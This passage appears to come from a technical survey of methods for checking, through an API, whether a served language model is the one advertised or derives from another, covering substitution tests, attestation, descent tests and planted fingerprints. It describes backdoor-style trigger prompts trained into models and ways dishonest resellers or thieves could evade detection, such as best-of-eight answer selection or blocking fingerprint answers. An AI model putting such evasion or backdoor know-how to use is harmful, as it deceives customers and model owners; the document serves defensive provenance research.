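The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always answers 42 and the other answers 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the divergence is about 0.31. The distance between two models is the average divergence over all the prompts.

Bruckner then split each model's answers in half. The two halves had a median distance of 0.140, compared with 0.463 for halves from different models. The equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold the test rejects 7.3% of true claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. With only eight of the 40 prompts, or about 120 questions, the equal error rate was 10.6%.

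These error rates apply when the trusted and tested answers were collected through the same mix of providers over the same period. When the trusted answers came from one provider and the tested ones from another, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The method also excludes models that always reason before answering, because their final word doesn't come directly from the distribution the method measures.

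In the survey of commercial endpoints, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from Alibaba's openly available Qwen3-235B. That is about the distance between two halves of one model's answers. The same model also sometimes behaved differently at different providers. Of 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The distance between Llama 3.2-3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail was 0.716, and GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure was 0.392 from GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service. Bruckner does not accuse anyone of fraud, since updated weights, authorised quantisation or caching can also change the answers.

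Zhang, Zhang and Qin use random numbers and strings to find out how often a provider substitutes another model. Their method, IRIS, trains a classifier on answers from known models and counts an answer as a "tell" if it would be unusual for the advertised model. If the advertised model produces tells at a rate a, the substitute at a rate q and the tested service at a rate f, the share of requests that go to the substitute is about

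ε = (f − a) / (q − a).

For example, if a is 2%, q is 62% and f is 20%, then ε is 0.18/0.60, or 30%.

In simulations using real answers from 17 models, some providers sent 30% of requests to a cheaper model. With 80 questions, IRIS detected this 85% of the time and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest services. These rates cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models. The models in the other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because they were closely related.

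When Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare providers of one openly available model, it distinguished 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantisation and software differences. A detected difference is therefore weak evidence that a provider has swapped in another model.

### When a conversation changes hands

All these methods compare an API's answers with answers collected separately, usually in new conversations. Tian showed in November 2026 that this fails when a dishonest reseller uses the advertised model for the start of a conversation and then switches to a cheaper one.

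A reseller has good reason to wait until later in a conversation to switch models, because later messages cost more to process. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with each message. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens, and switching models after the fourth turn saved 52% to 61% of the bill.

The cheaper model also becomes harder to recognise because it imitates the style of the earlier answers. Tian trained a classifier to recognise 11 models by their writing and set its threshold to flag about 5% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's own answers. The table shows how often it detected three substitutes for Sonnet:

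| Substitute | In its own conversation | After taking over from Sonnet | After taking over, with a retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% | 55% |

Retraining the classifier on conversations in which one model took over from another didn't help with MiniMax, which was not among the models it was trained to recognize. Some models are harder to imitate. When DeepSeek took over from GPT-6.1 Sol, detection fell only from 98% to 92%.

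Tian rewrote the earlier answers while keeping their content, to find out what the second model was imitating. Paraphrasing them with another model removed much of the effect, and rewriting them in a third model's style made the second model's new answers resemble the third model's. The second model was therefore imitating style, not just continuing the same subject.

Asking for random numbers avoids this problem, since the substitutes kept their own answer patterns after taking over. But a long conversation also changes the answers of a model that hasn't been replaced. Gemma-3-27B gave 3 as its "random digit" 94% of the time in new conversations, but gave 7 in 77% of cases in long ones. With a threshold based on new conversations, the test wrongly flagged Gemma in every long session and Claude Sonnet in 28% of them. The MMD test did worse, rejecting each of the nine models that hadn't been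 replaced at least 55% of the time.

### The Lineup test

Tian's solution, called Lineup, is to compare answers to the same conversation. After each turn to be checked, the tester sends the whole conversation up to that point to the official API of the advertised model, usually four times. A classifier scores how typical each answer is of that model. The tester then works out where the reseller's answer ranks among the official ones:

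u = (L + V(E + 1)) / (m + 1),

where m is the number of official answers, L is how many of them have a lower score than the reseller's, E is the number of ties and V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the reseller is honest, all five answers come from the same model with the same history, so each is equally likely to have the lowest score. This makes u equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however good or bad the classifier is.

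One turn isn't enough to decide. With four official answers, even if the reseller's answer always scores lowest, u is a random number between 0 and 0.2, so it falls below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. Lineup therefore combines k turns by Fisher's method, adding up −2 ln u for each. If four turns give 0.08, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.30, the total is 17.2. This is above the 5% threshold of 15.5, so the test flags the reseller even though none of the four values is below 0.05.

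Tian tested this on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with three substitutes for each. After four turns, Lineup detected 81% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions. The 16 official answers cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. A variant that replaces the ranks with an MMD calculation on the classifier's internal activations detected every substitution, with about the same false-alarm rate.

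The official answers have to be collected at the same time as the reseller's. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days later, and the test wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest sessions. A reseller who knows the scoring method can generate several answers and return the most convincing one. In experiments with openly available models, choosing the best of eight lowered Lineup's detection rate from 90% to 78%, though it did not work against the MMD variant.

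In practice, the tester also needs access to the official API. Many people use resellers because they can't get that access, so they would have to rely on someone else to run the test. Tian tested ordinary chats, but resellers' customers mostly run coding agents, which have long system prompts and use tools.

### Hardware attestation

A provider willing to cooperate can offer stronger evidence than a statistical test, for example by disclosing more about each answer. If the provider returns token probabilities, a customer with a copy of the model can compare them with the copy's, which Cai and colleagues consider the strongest check that uses software alone. But many providers don't return them, and small differences between chips and programs still affect the numbers. A provider could also share the random seed used for sampling, which would let a tester check the choice of individual tokens.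 *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a model's output, points out that the MMD and rank tests don't use a shared seed and only check whether the answers fit a distribution.

Another option is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program and weights it has loaded. The customer compares this with a published hash, a short code calculated from the weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so attestation can detect the 8-bit quantisation that statistical tests often miss.

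Cai and colleagues measured how much hardware protection slows Llama-3-8B on an NVIDIA H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced 943 tokens a second, compared with 971 without protection, a loss of about 3%. With one request at a time, the loss was about 15%. Proving the computation mathematically, without special hardware, would be far slower. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier.

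The main obstacle is that customers can't attest a model themselves. The provider has to install suitable hardware, use software that outsiders can inspect, and ensure that the answers come from the protected model. Somebody trustworthy must also publish the correct hash, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A dishonest reseller has no reason to do any of this, so customers still need statistical tests for providers who refuse. Attestation also identifies only the exact file running, so it can't show whether the file's weights derive from another company's model.

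## Testing through an API whether one language model descends from another

An identity test can miss a stolen model because the model's answers change as soon as the copier fine-tunes it. A descent test has to tolerate such changes but still reject independent models, even those very similar to the source. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a source model and its derivative.

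A high matching rate is not enough to show that one model descends from another. The tester has to know how often the models would agree without copying, or find behaviour that copies inherit and other models don't share.

### Agreement on the next token

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use other models to estimate how much agreement to expect. The tester sends the source and the suspect the same T short, random prompts and compares only the first token of each answer. Prompts with an obvious continuation are not useful, because nearly every model continues "To be or not to" with "be".

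The share of prompts on which the two models give the same token is μ. The tester then measures the suspect's agreement μᵢ with each of several control models, which have similar abilities to the source but can't be the suspect's ancestors. A standard z-test shows whether μ is significantly higher than μᵢ:

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2a(1 − a)/T),

where a is the average of μ and μᵢ. The tester reports a match only if the suspect agrees significantly more with the source than with every control model.

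Suppose the suspect agrees with the source on 40% of 1,000 prompts, and with three control models on 30%, 34% and 37%. The z-values are 4.7, 2.8 and 1.4, giving p-values of about 0.000001, 0.003 and 0.08. Each comparison adds a chance of error, so the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni rule, which requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05. The largest here, 0.08, is too high, so the tester can't report a match. With the same percentages on 5,000 prompts, the largest p-value would be 0.001 and the tester would report a match.

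Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face with up to 4 billion parameters. The method found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct.

The 5% limit on false positives covers only errors due to the random choice of prompts, not similarity that has a cause other than descent. Two independent medical models may agree often because they learned the same subject. If the source writes code and all the controls are general-purpose models, an independent coding model will probably resemble the source more than any control does. Conversely, if one of the controls secretly derives from the source, a real copy won't stand out. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the size of these errors, only measure it in experiments.

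### Prompts that draw a chosen answer

A tester can search for prompts to which the source model responds unusually, instead of using random ones. TRAP, published in 2024, starts by choosing a random string as the answer. A program then adjusts meaningless text at the end of the prompt, token by token, until the source model gives that answer. There is no particular reason to expect that answer from other models.

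TRAP works well for recognising one exact model. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), Wu, Bai and colleagues tested it through OpenRouter, a commercial service that offers many models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.45 on TRAP's prompts, and three unrelated models scored 0.

Descendants are harder to recognise because the program fits each prompt to the source's exact weights. The chosen answer is normally very improbable, so even a small change to the weights may restore an ordinary answer. TRAP's prompts were also meant to fail on other models, and a fine-tuned copy is another model in this respect. When Wu and colleagues included fine-tuned, pruned and otherwise modified copies, TRAP's AUC ranged from 0.600 for Mistral-7B to 0.929 for a small Qwen model.

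*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, describes LLMPrint, a method that requires a copy to preserve less of the original model's behaviour. LLMPrint records only which of two words a model is more likely to say. Each prompt asks for a random word and ends with text optimised to meet two conditions. The preferred word must be at least as probable as all the words outside the pair combined, so that a modified copy will probably still choose from the pair. The other word must be nearly as probable as the preferred one, so that an independent model may well have the opposite preference.

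About 300 such pairs make a fingerprint. To test a suspect, the owner sends each prompt 100 times, counts which word comes up more often and calculates the share of pairs on which the suspect has the source's preference. The threshold comes from models known to be unrelated:

τ = average share + z × standard deviation,

where z is a number the tester chooses. If unrelated models agree with the source on 52% of pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, then z = 3 gives a threshold of 61%. The full test takes 30,000 one-word answers. If the API returns the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, 300 queries are enough.

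Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five source models and about 700 fine-tuned or quantised variants. Using text alone, it detected 87% to 96% of the fine-tuned copies and 81% to 98% of the quantised ones, with false positive rates of at most 1.5%. The unrelated models for each source were all variants of the other four sources, so the low false positive rates are based on only a few independent families.

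Many of the copies that LLMPrint missed performed much worse than the original models. The missed versions of Mistral-7B had lost an average of 22 percentage points on whichever of three benchmark scores had fallen most. But the missed versions of a small DeepSeek model had lost an average of only 6 points by the same measure, so damage to the copy doesn't explain every failure.

In the same study, TRAP detected 60% of fine-tuned copies of Llama-3-8B but wrongly flagged 50% of unrelated models. This is hard to reconcile with the OpenRouter test, in which no unrelated model gave any of TRAP's chosen answers. The two groups used different settings and models, and a method's score can vary widely between research groups.

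### Sensitivity to small changes in the prompt

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how a model's answers change when the prompt changes slightly, and argue that these changes reveal more about the weights than the answers themselves do. Using an approximation, they prove that for a single unit of a neural network, the rate at which the output changes with the input carries more information about the unit's weight than the output does. A language model contains a vast number of such units, and a tester sees only text, so the proof is a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

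Their method, ZeroPrint, starts with two unfinished pieces of code that the model has to complete. For each one it makes four variants by replacing a few words with similar ones. The tester sends every version 20 times, which makes 200 queries in total. An existing language model converts each prompt and answer into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, and the tester averages the embeddings of the 20 answers. If Δx is the change in the prompt's embedding and Δy is the change in the average answer's, ZeroPrint looks for a matrix J such that

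Δy ≈ J Δx.

J is the fingerprint, and the tester calculates the correlation between the source's J and the suspect's. But J has almost 590,000 entries, and each prompt provides only four pairs of changes for estimating them. Many matrices fit the data equally well, so the program picks one with small entries. With 14 variants per prompt instead of four, the AUC rose from 0.720 to 0.778.

Other groups obtained very different results. Wu and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.913 for ZeroPrint on their models, while Zhang and colleagues measured 0.617 on theirs. In the OpenRouter test, ZeroPrint gave two unrelated models higher scores than the source model. This is a serious failure for a descent test, because an unmodified copy should be the easiest to recognise.

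### Multiple-choice answers

Language models are hard to compare by their free-text answers because a model can express the same answer in many ways. Two methods from summer 2026 avoid this problem by asking multiple-choice questions, so the model acts something like a classifier with four labels.

Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting, by Wu and colleagues, keeps TRAP's idea of drawing out an unlikely answer but limits the choice to A, B, C or D. The owner takes a question and picks an option to which the source gives a very low probability. A program then searches for a short text that makes the source pick that option when placed before the question. The score is the share of 20 such prompts on which the suspect picks the owner's option.

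Wu and colleagues measure the strength of each prompt by the log-odds of the chosen option, L = ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is its probability. The margin is

Γ = min(L with the added text, −L without it).

If the text raises the option's probability from 2% to 95%, the two values are 2.9 and 3.9, so Γ is 2.9. Now suppose that modifying the source lowers L by at most d, and that the added text leaves an independent model's L at most e above the source's original value. Then

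P(derived model picks the option) ≥ σ(Γ − d)

P(independent model picks the option) ≤ σ(e − Γ),

where σ is the function that LiteGuard uses, which here turns log-odds back into a probability. For 90% of the cases they measured, d was at most about 2.97 and e at most about 3.98. With Γ = 4, a derived model would therefore pick the option at least 74% of the time and an independent one at most 50%. This suggests making Γ as large as possible, but stronger prompts also work better on independent models, which increases e. Wu and colleagues therefore stop the search once Γ reaches a set value.

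The evaluation covered four source models, each with 9 to 16 derived models and 8 to 11 independent ones. The AUC was 1.000 for three sources and 0.944 for Llama-3-8B, an average of 0.986. There were too few independent models to distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 10%. Despite the high AUCs, the original Mistral-7B picked the chosen option on only 60% of its own prompts, compared with 43% for its derived models and 16% for independent models.

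Stemma, the method of Zhang and colleagues, needs no added text. It uses questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, that the source model already gets wrong. This is close to the Anna Karenina baseline for image classifiers, except that Stemma also checks how useful each mistake is. The owner asks the source 3,000 questions with the options in four different orders and keeps those that meet these conditions:

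- The source picks the same wrong option in more than half of the orders.
- It prefers that option by a clear margin, so that small changes to the weights are unlikely to alter the choice.
- An unrelated model seldom picks the same wrong option.

The best 40 questions form the fingerprint. The suspect answers each in all four orders, and the score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source's choice.

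Selected questions distinguish descendants from unrelated models much better than random ones. On 40 random questions, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the source's answer 32 times and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B gave it 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10. Across all the models, the AUC was 0.751 with random questions and 0.967 with selected ones. Preparing a fingerprint took about four and a half minutes, while Wu and colleagues needed 20 minutes for each of their 20 prompts, even on a small model.

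Zhang and colleagues compared Stemma with four earlier methods on 56 models from five families. They did so twice because the format of the prompt turned out to be important. A base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions, simply continues plain text. Software for a chat model puts the prompt inside a template that marks who is speaking. In the first comparison each model received its usual format, and in the second they all received plain text:

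| Method | AUC, usual formats | Detected at 1% false positives | AUC, plain text | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 10.2% | 0.652 | 4.1% |
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 7.1% | 0.625 | 8.2% |
| Next-token agreement | 0.556 | 19.4% | 0.988 | 81.6% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 19.4% | 0.807 | 13.3% |
| Stemma | 0.967 | 87.8% | 0.965 | 89.8% |

The AUC of next-token agreement rose from near chance to the highest in the table, even though Zhang and colleagues used only the matching rate and left out the control models. The models' next tokens evidently contain strong evidence of descent, but a chat template can hide it. Someone testing a commercial chat service usually can't remove the template, so the first comparison is closer to real testing conditions.

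The result for LLMPrint is less informative, because the near-chance AUC may be due partly to testing a reduced version of the method. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the full method would take more than 240 days of computing on one graphics chip, so they used 100 word pairs instead of 300 and a fifth of the optimisation steps.

Stemma also remained accurate under changes to how a provider runs the model, with an AUC of 0.995 over 1,260 pairs. Zhang and colleagues varied the system prompt, sampling settings and inserted documents, and asked some models to reason step by step. But the questions come from a public collection, so a copier could try to avoid detection by training the model to answer such questions differently.

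Wu and colleagues simulated a copier who had obtained half of the owner's prompts. Fine-tuning could eventually remove the source's answers to those prompts, but many of the other prompts still worked. This gives owners good reason to keep some prompts secret.

### Scoring the suspect's text with the source model

All of these methods compare two models' answers, but sampling makes the answers vary, especially when a model reasons at length. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead use the source model to calculate how probable the suspect's text is. Even if a copy never writes the same answer twice, the source model should consistently assign fairly high probabilities to the copy's words.

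The tester gives the suspect ordinary problems in mathematics, logic or programming. The source and three independent reference models then each calculate the probability of every token in the suspect's answers. This produces a table with one row per model and one column per token. A small neural network, trained on answers from the source and the reference models, turns each table into a list of numbers. The tester averages the suspect's lists and measures the cosine similarity sₘ between this average and the typical list for each known model m. The score is

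s_source × exp(κ s_source) / Σ exp(κ sₘ),

where κ controls how much small differences matter. Suppose κ is 5 and the suspect's similarity is 0.9 to the source and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to the reference models. The score is 0.71. If the first reference model's similarity were 0.85 instead, the score would fall to 0.47, because the suspect would no longer resemble the source in particular.

For three source models that reason before answering, the method detected 89% to 93% of copies at a 3% false positive rate. The comparison leaves out TRAP because its search for prompts failed on these models. For three ordinary chat models, the method detected 100% of the copies of Qwen2.5-7B, 87% of those of Mistral-7B and 54% of those of Llama-3.1-8B. TRAP did better on Llama, detecting 74% of the copies. Some of the copies had unchanged weights and differed only in their system prompt or inserted documents,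 which made them easier to recognise than fine-tuned or merged models.

A much simpler score, based only on the probability the source model assigns to the suspect's text, had a higher AUC than the full method for one reasoning model (0.965 against 0.946). But at a 3% false positive rate, it detected only 72% of that model's copies, while the full method detected 93%. The reference models seem to help mainly by preventing false matches.

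### The order of the training data

None of these methods can calculate how often an independent model trained on similar data would match. Kuditipudi and colleagues solve this problem by testing for traces of the order in which the source was trained on its examples, because similar data can't explain such traces.

Language models tend to remember recent training examples better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment that someone has erased and written on again. If a suspect derives from the source, it should find examples from late in the source's training slightly more probable than early ones. The tester takes n training examples xᵢ with their positions tᵢ in the training order and calculates

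φ = ρ(log P(xᵢ), tᵢ),

where P(xᵢ) is the probability the suspect assigns to the example and ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the test works better if the tester first subtracts the log-probability under an independent model.

Developers normally shuffle their training data at random. An independent model is unrelated to that shuffle, so any correlation is due to chance, even if both developers used exactly the same data. This gives a precise p-value, much as Zhu and colleagues obtained one by shuffling a model's hidden units. The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but the number of examples, n, can be very large. A correlation of 0.01 is within the range expected by chance when n = 1,000, but when n = 1,000,000 it is ten times the typical chance value, and the p-value is about 10⁻²³.

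Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers published the training order. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but about six. Three of the weakest results came from small Pythia derivatives that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test could still detect the order of OLMo-7B's first pass through the data after the model had trained on another 544 billion tokens. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰, but the test needed 64 million tokens of queries.

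To check the effect of similar training data, researchers compared two versions of Pythia-6.9B trained on nearly the same text in different orders. One showed a clear correlation with its own training order, and the other showed almost none. They also found that Pythia-2.8B-deduped, a model often used to study training, was apparently trained on a different dataset from the one in its documentation (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

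The test needs the source's training examples in the order they were used and the suspect's probabilities for them, but not the suspect's weights. If an API returns only text, the tester can estimate the probabilities from the tokens the suspect predicts. Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained low p-values even with one query per estimate. Outsiders can't run the test on most commercial source models because developers keep their training data secret. A developer could let others check a result by revealing the order of only some examples, such as Wikipedia articles.

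The p-value also rules out only chance as the explanation for a match. If a developer publishes the training order and someone else trains a new model on the same data in that order, the new model could match without containing any of the source's weights.

Sometimes a tester can't query the suspect model and has only text it wrote, such as posts by a social media account. One version of the test counts how often eight-token sequences from the text occur in each batch of training data, and checks whether later batches have more matches. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens of text and 0.0003 with 19 million, so the test needs far more text than a few posts.

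Another version of the test repeats the last part of the source model's training several times with the data in a new order, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained models do. In experiments with tiny models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With two retrained models for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. But in the tiny models, this version stopped working once the copier had fine-tuned the source model on about 1% as much data as its original training used.

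## Fingerprints planted before release

Unlike the trace left by the order of the training data, a planted fingerprint is deliberate. The owner trains the model to give secret answers to secret questions, then asks a suspect model the same questions through its API. A copy has the same weights, so it gives the same answers, while an independent model is unlikely to. The training can make the model less accurate, and it can't protect models that have already been released.

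### Instructional Fingerprinting

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, used the same technique to protect models. They wrote ten secret prompts, each a jumble of characters from sources such as classical Chinese and Japanese Pokémon names, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". They trained the model to answer all ten with the Japanese word for hedgehog. They mixed the prompts with 50 ordinary instructions so that the model would keep behaving normally. Training Llama 2-13B on these 60 examples took less than a minute.

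The simplest version did not work well. After further fine-tuning, ten of the 11 models gave the secret answer to only 32% to 44% of the prompts, and planting the fingerprint had also lowered their benchmark scores. Xu, Wang and colleagues found two remedies. One is an adapter, a small extra component that the owner trains with the model but keeps private. To test a suspect, the owner combines the adapter with the suspect's embeddings and the rest of the original model. This recovered every answer from all 11 models, but it requires white-box access.

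The other remedy, which works through an API, places the jumble inside an ordinary-looking conversation and trains the model only on the answer. After fine-tuning, the models still gave all the answers in 11 of 12 combinations of model and fine-tuning data, and 75% of them in the other.

This fingerprint is hard to keep secret. One fine-tuned version of Llama 2-13B gave the secret answer to 35.7% of prompts that resembled the real ones, so a thief who knew the format might find the answer by guessing prompts. Because all ten real prompts share one answer, a thief who sees a single test can also disable the whole fingerprint by blocking that word.

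It is also hard to prove that the pairs are genuine. Anyone can ask a model ten odd questions, write down its answers and claim afterwards to have planted them. Xu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ruling this out may require a trusted third party.

### Chain & Hash

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, make such claims harder to invent by letting a calculation choose the answers. The owner writes a list Q of k questions and a list R of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". For each question qᵢ, a program computes

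Hᵢ = SHA-256(qᵢ ‖ Q ‖ R)

j = Hᵢ mod 256,

where ‖ means joining texts together and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The number j is the remainder when Hᵢ is divided by 256, and the answer to question i is number j on the list. If the remainder is 42, for example, the owner trains the model to give answer 42.

A hash function always gives the same result for the same text, but nobody knows a practical way to find a text that gives a chosen result. So the owner can't choose which answer goes with which question. Every hash also covers the whole list of questions, so changing one word in one question changes the answers assigned to all of them. A forger who has found nine questions that fit a model's existing answers can't keep replacing the tenth until it fits too, because each replacement changes the answers assigned to the other nine.

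If a model's answers have nothing to do with the hashes, the chance that it matches all k of them is at most

(1/256)ᵏ.

The probability is about 0.4% for one question, one in 65,536 for two, about one in 17 million for three and about one in 10²⁴ for ten.

But Russinovich and colleagues require only two matches out of ten, so that a damaged fingerprint still counts. If p is the chance of matching one answer, the chance of at least two matches is

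1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹.

With p = 1/256, the false positive rate is 0.00067, or about one in 1,500. Unrelated models match less often than this because they can produce answers that aren't on the list. Russinovich and colleagues measured a p below 1/1,000, which gives a false positive rate of 0.0000448, or about one in 22,000.

These odds assume the accuser made only one pair of lists. A dishonest accuser could ask somebody else's model ten questions, put its answers on the list of 256 and keep rearranging the list. Each new order changes all the hashes, and about one order in 1,500 would link at least two questions to the answers the model already gives, so a computer could find one almost instantly. Matching all ten would take about 10²⁴ attempts, so the low threshold removes most of the protection the hash provides.

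Owners can close this gap by publishing a hash of both lists before releasing the model. This hash, called a commitment, doesn't reveal the questions. In a dispute, the owner shows the lists and anyone can check that they produce the published hash. This proves that the owner had fixed the lists before anyone outside could query the model.

A thief can also plant a second fingerprint in a stolen copy, and then both parties' questions will work on it. Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by testing the earliest public version, where only the owner's fingerprint works.

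They set five goals for a planted fingerprint, and their terms differ somewhat from those of other authors:

- Transparency means that the fingerprint is hard to notice and doesn't make the model less useful.
- Efficiency means that a test needs little computing and few queries.
- Persistence means that the fingerprint survives changes in how someone runs the model, such as a new system prompt.
- Robustness means that it survives changes to the weights.
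- Unforgeability means that nobody can make up a valid claim afterwards.

Training each fingerprint question with many different system prompts helps the fingerprint persist when the system prompt changes. Without this step, telling a model to answer like a pirate made the fingerprint disappear. With it, the models gave the right answer to random-token questions with a probability above 99%, whatever the system prompt, and to natural questions with an average probability of 82.8%. The API version of Instructional Fingerprinting fell below 4% when the system prompt asked for courteous answers.

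Most benchmark scores fell by less than 2% or rose, though one version of Llama-3-8B lost 6.2% of its score on maths problems. The most damaging attack Russinovich and colleagues tried was having GPT-4o reword every answer. Only two of the ten fingerprint answers survived, just enough to meet the threshold.

### Perinucleus sampling

Every test reveals some of the owner's questions to whoever runs the suspect service. A thief who keeps a log of queries can block those questions or train the model to answer them differently, so the owner needs new ones for the next test.

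An owner who gives each customer a differently fingerprinted version needs even more fingerprints. Two dishonest customers could compare their versions' answers and suppress any that differ, leaving only the fingerprints both versions share. Russinovich and colleagues calculate that N versions need at least N(N − 1) fingerprints for every pair to share two that are unique to that pair, which comes to 9,900 for 100 customers.

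Training a model to give thousands of absurd answers would probably damage it. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore choose answers that are unlikely but plausible for the model. Their method, Perinucleus sampling, ranks the possible next tokens by probability and takes the most probable ones, called the nucleus, until their total probability reaches a threshold t. It then picks at random one of the k tokens ranked just below the nucleus. They used t = 0.8 and k = 3.

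Suppose the question is which soup is best on a cold day, and the model's probabilities are as follows:

| Answer | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tomato | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Lentil | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Pumpkin | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Miso | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Leek | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The first three answers, pumpkin, miso and leek, form the nucleus, so the secret answer is one of them. Training only has to make a reasonable answer more probable, which changes the model less than teaching it to answer "hedgehog".

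Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of accuracy. That is enough for more than 2,400 tests of ten questions each. Some other models lost about 5% of their original score. When the team planted 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% survived fine-tuning.

A plausible answer is weaker evidence than an absurd one because an unrelated model might also give it. But the answer is chosen at random from three tokens, so a model that has no information about the choice can match it at most a third of the time on average. With 100 questions, the chance of 60 or more matches is then below one in a million. The owner can also choose the token with a hash, as in Chain & Hash, which makes it harder to invent the question-answer pairs afterwards.

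System prompts can also stop this method from working. When Russinovich and colleagues tested it with system prompts such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, fewer than 10% of the fingerprints worked. Including the chat template in training raised this to about 90%, but the model then no longer followed system prompts reliably in ordinary use.

### A thief who controls the answers

A thief who runs a stolen model can change its answers before anyone sees them. Deleting or replacing a few words defeats a test that requires an exact match. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) also considers a thief who sees a secret pair in one court case and passes it to an accomplice, who trains another copy to forget it. Its method replaces the list of pairs with a secret code that the model learns to read.

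The method has these steps:

1. A registration authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits and chooses a set of ordinary texts, such as news items.
2. A program uses the key to generate the weights of a small network, the encoder, which turns a text x into a coded string E(x).
3. The owner trains the language model to recover the text from the coded string. The encoder stays outside the model, so a thief who has the weights doesn't get it.
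4. In a dispute, a judge encodes one of the texts, sends the result to the suspect's API and measures how similar the answer is to the original text.

The similarity measure is BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that two texts share, so the answer doesn't have to match exactly. The model also learns to give its answer in a Reed–Solomon code, the kind CDs use to cope with scratches. The code adds redundancy so that a program can recover a text even when parts are missing or wrong.

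The judge uses a different text each time. A copy trained to forget one pair can still read the code, and in Xiong and colleagues' experiments iSeal kept working after such training while earlier methods failed. It had a 100% success rate on 12 models against more than ten attacks, including word deletion, synonym swaps and paraphrasing. It never worked with a wrong key, even one that differed by a single digit.

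However, the method lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on a set of language tasks from 64% to 55%, though three other models lost only one to three percentage points. The coded questions are also easy to spot, so a thief could refuse to answer them. The proof that a few observations don't reveal the code assumes a linear encoder, and in general anyone who sees enough inputs and outputs of a linear function can reconstruct it. Everyone also has to trust the judge and the registration authority.

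### Memorised news articles

In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) fine-tune the model on 100 ordinary news articles, rather than on strange questions with set answers, and later check whether the suspect model has memorised them. A model that has memorised a text assigns a much higher probability to the exact wording than to slightly altered versions, and this difference should be smaller in a model that hasn't.

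To measure this, the tester makes ten variants of each article by replacing 30% of its tokens, and calculates

d = log P(article) − average log P(variant),

where P is the probability that a model assigns to the text. Some articles have a high d for any model because they contain common phrases. The tester therefore subtracts the d of a reference model, which the owner has trained on 1,000 other articles from the same collection. If d is 30 for the suspect and 10 for the reference model, the article scores 20.

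Xu, Han and Xing set the threshold for each suspect model so that at most 5% of articles the model wasn't trained on count as memorised. In unmodified fingerprinted models, 97% to 100% of the planted articles counted as memorised. After further fine-tuning, 15% to 98% did, depending on the model and the data. Chain & Hash failed all 12 of the same fine-tuning tests, although Russinovich and colleagues had found it usually survived fine-tuning.

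The 5% false positive rate applies to each article, not to the model as a whole. An unrelated model should pass on about five of 100 articles, so passing on 15 is much weaker evidence than passing on 98. Xu, Han and Xing did not measure how often the method would wrongly flag a whole model.

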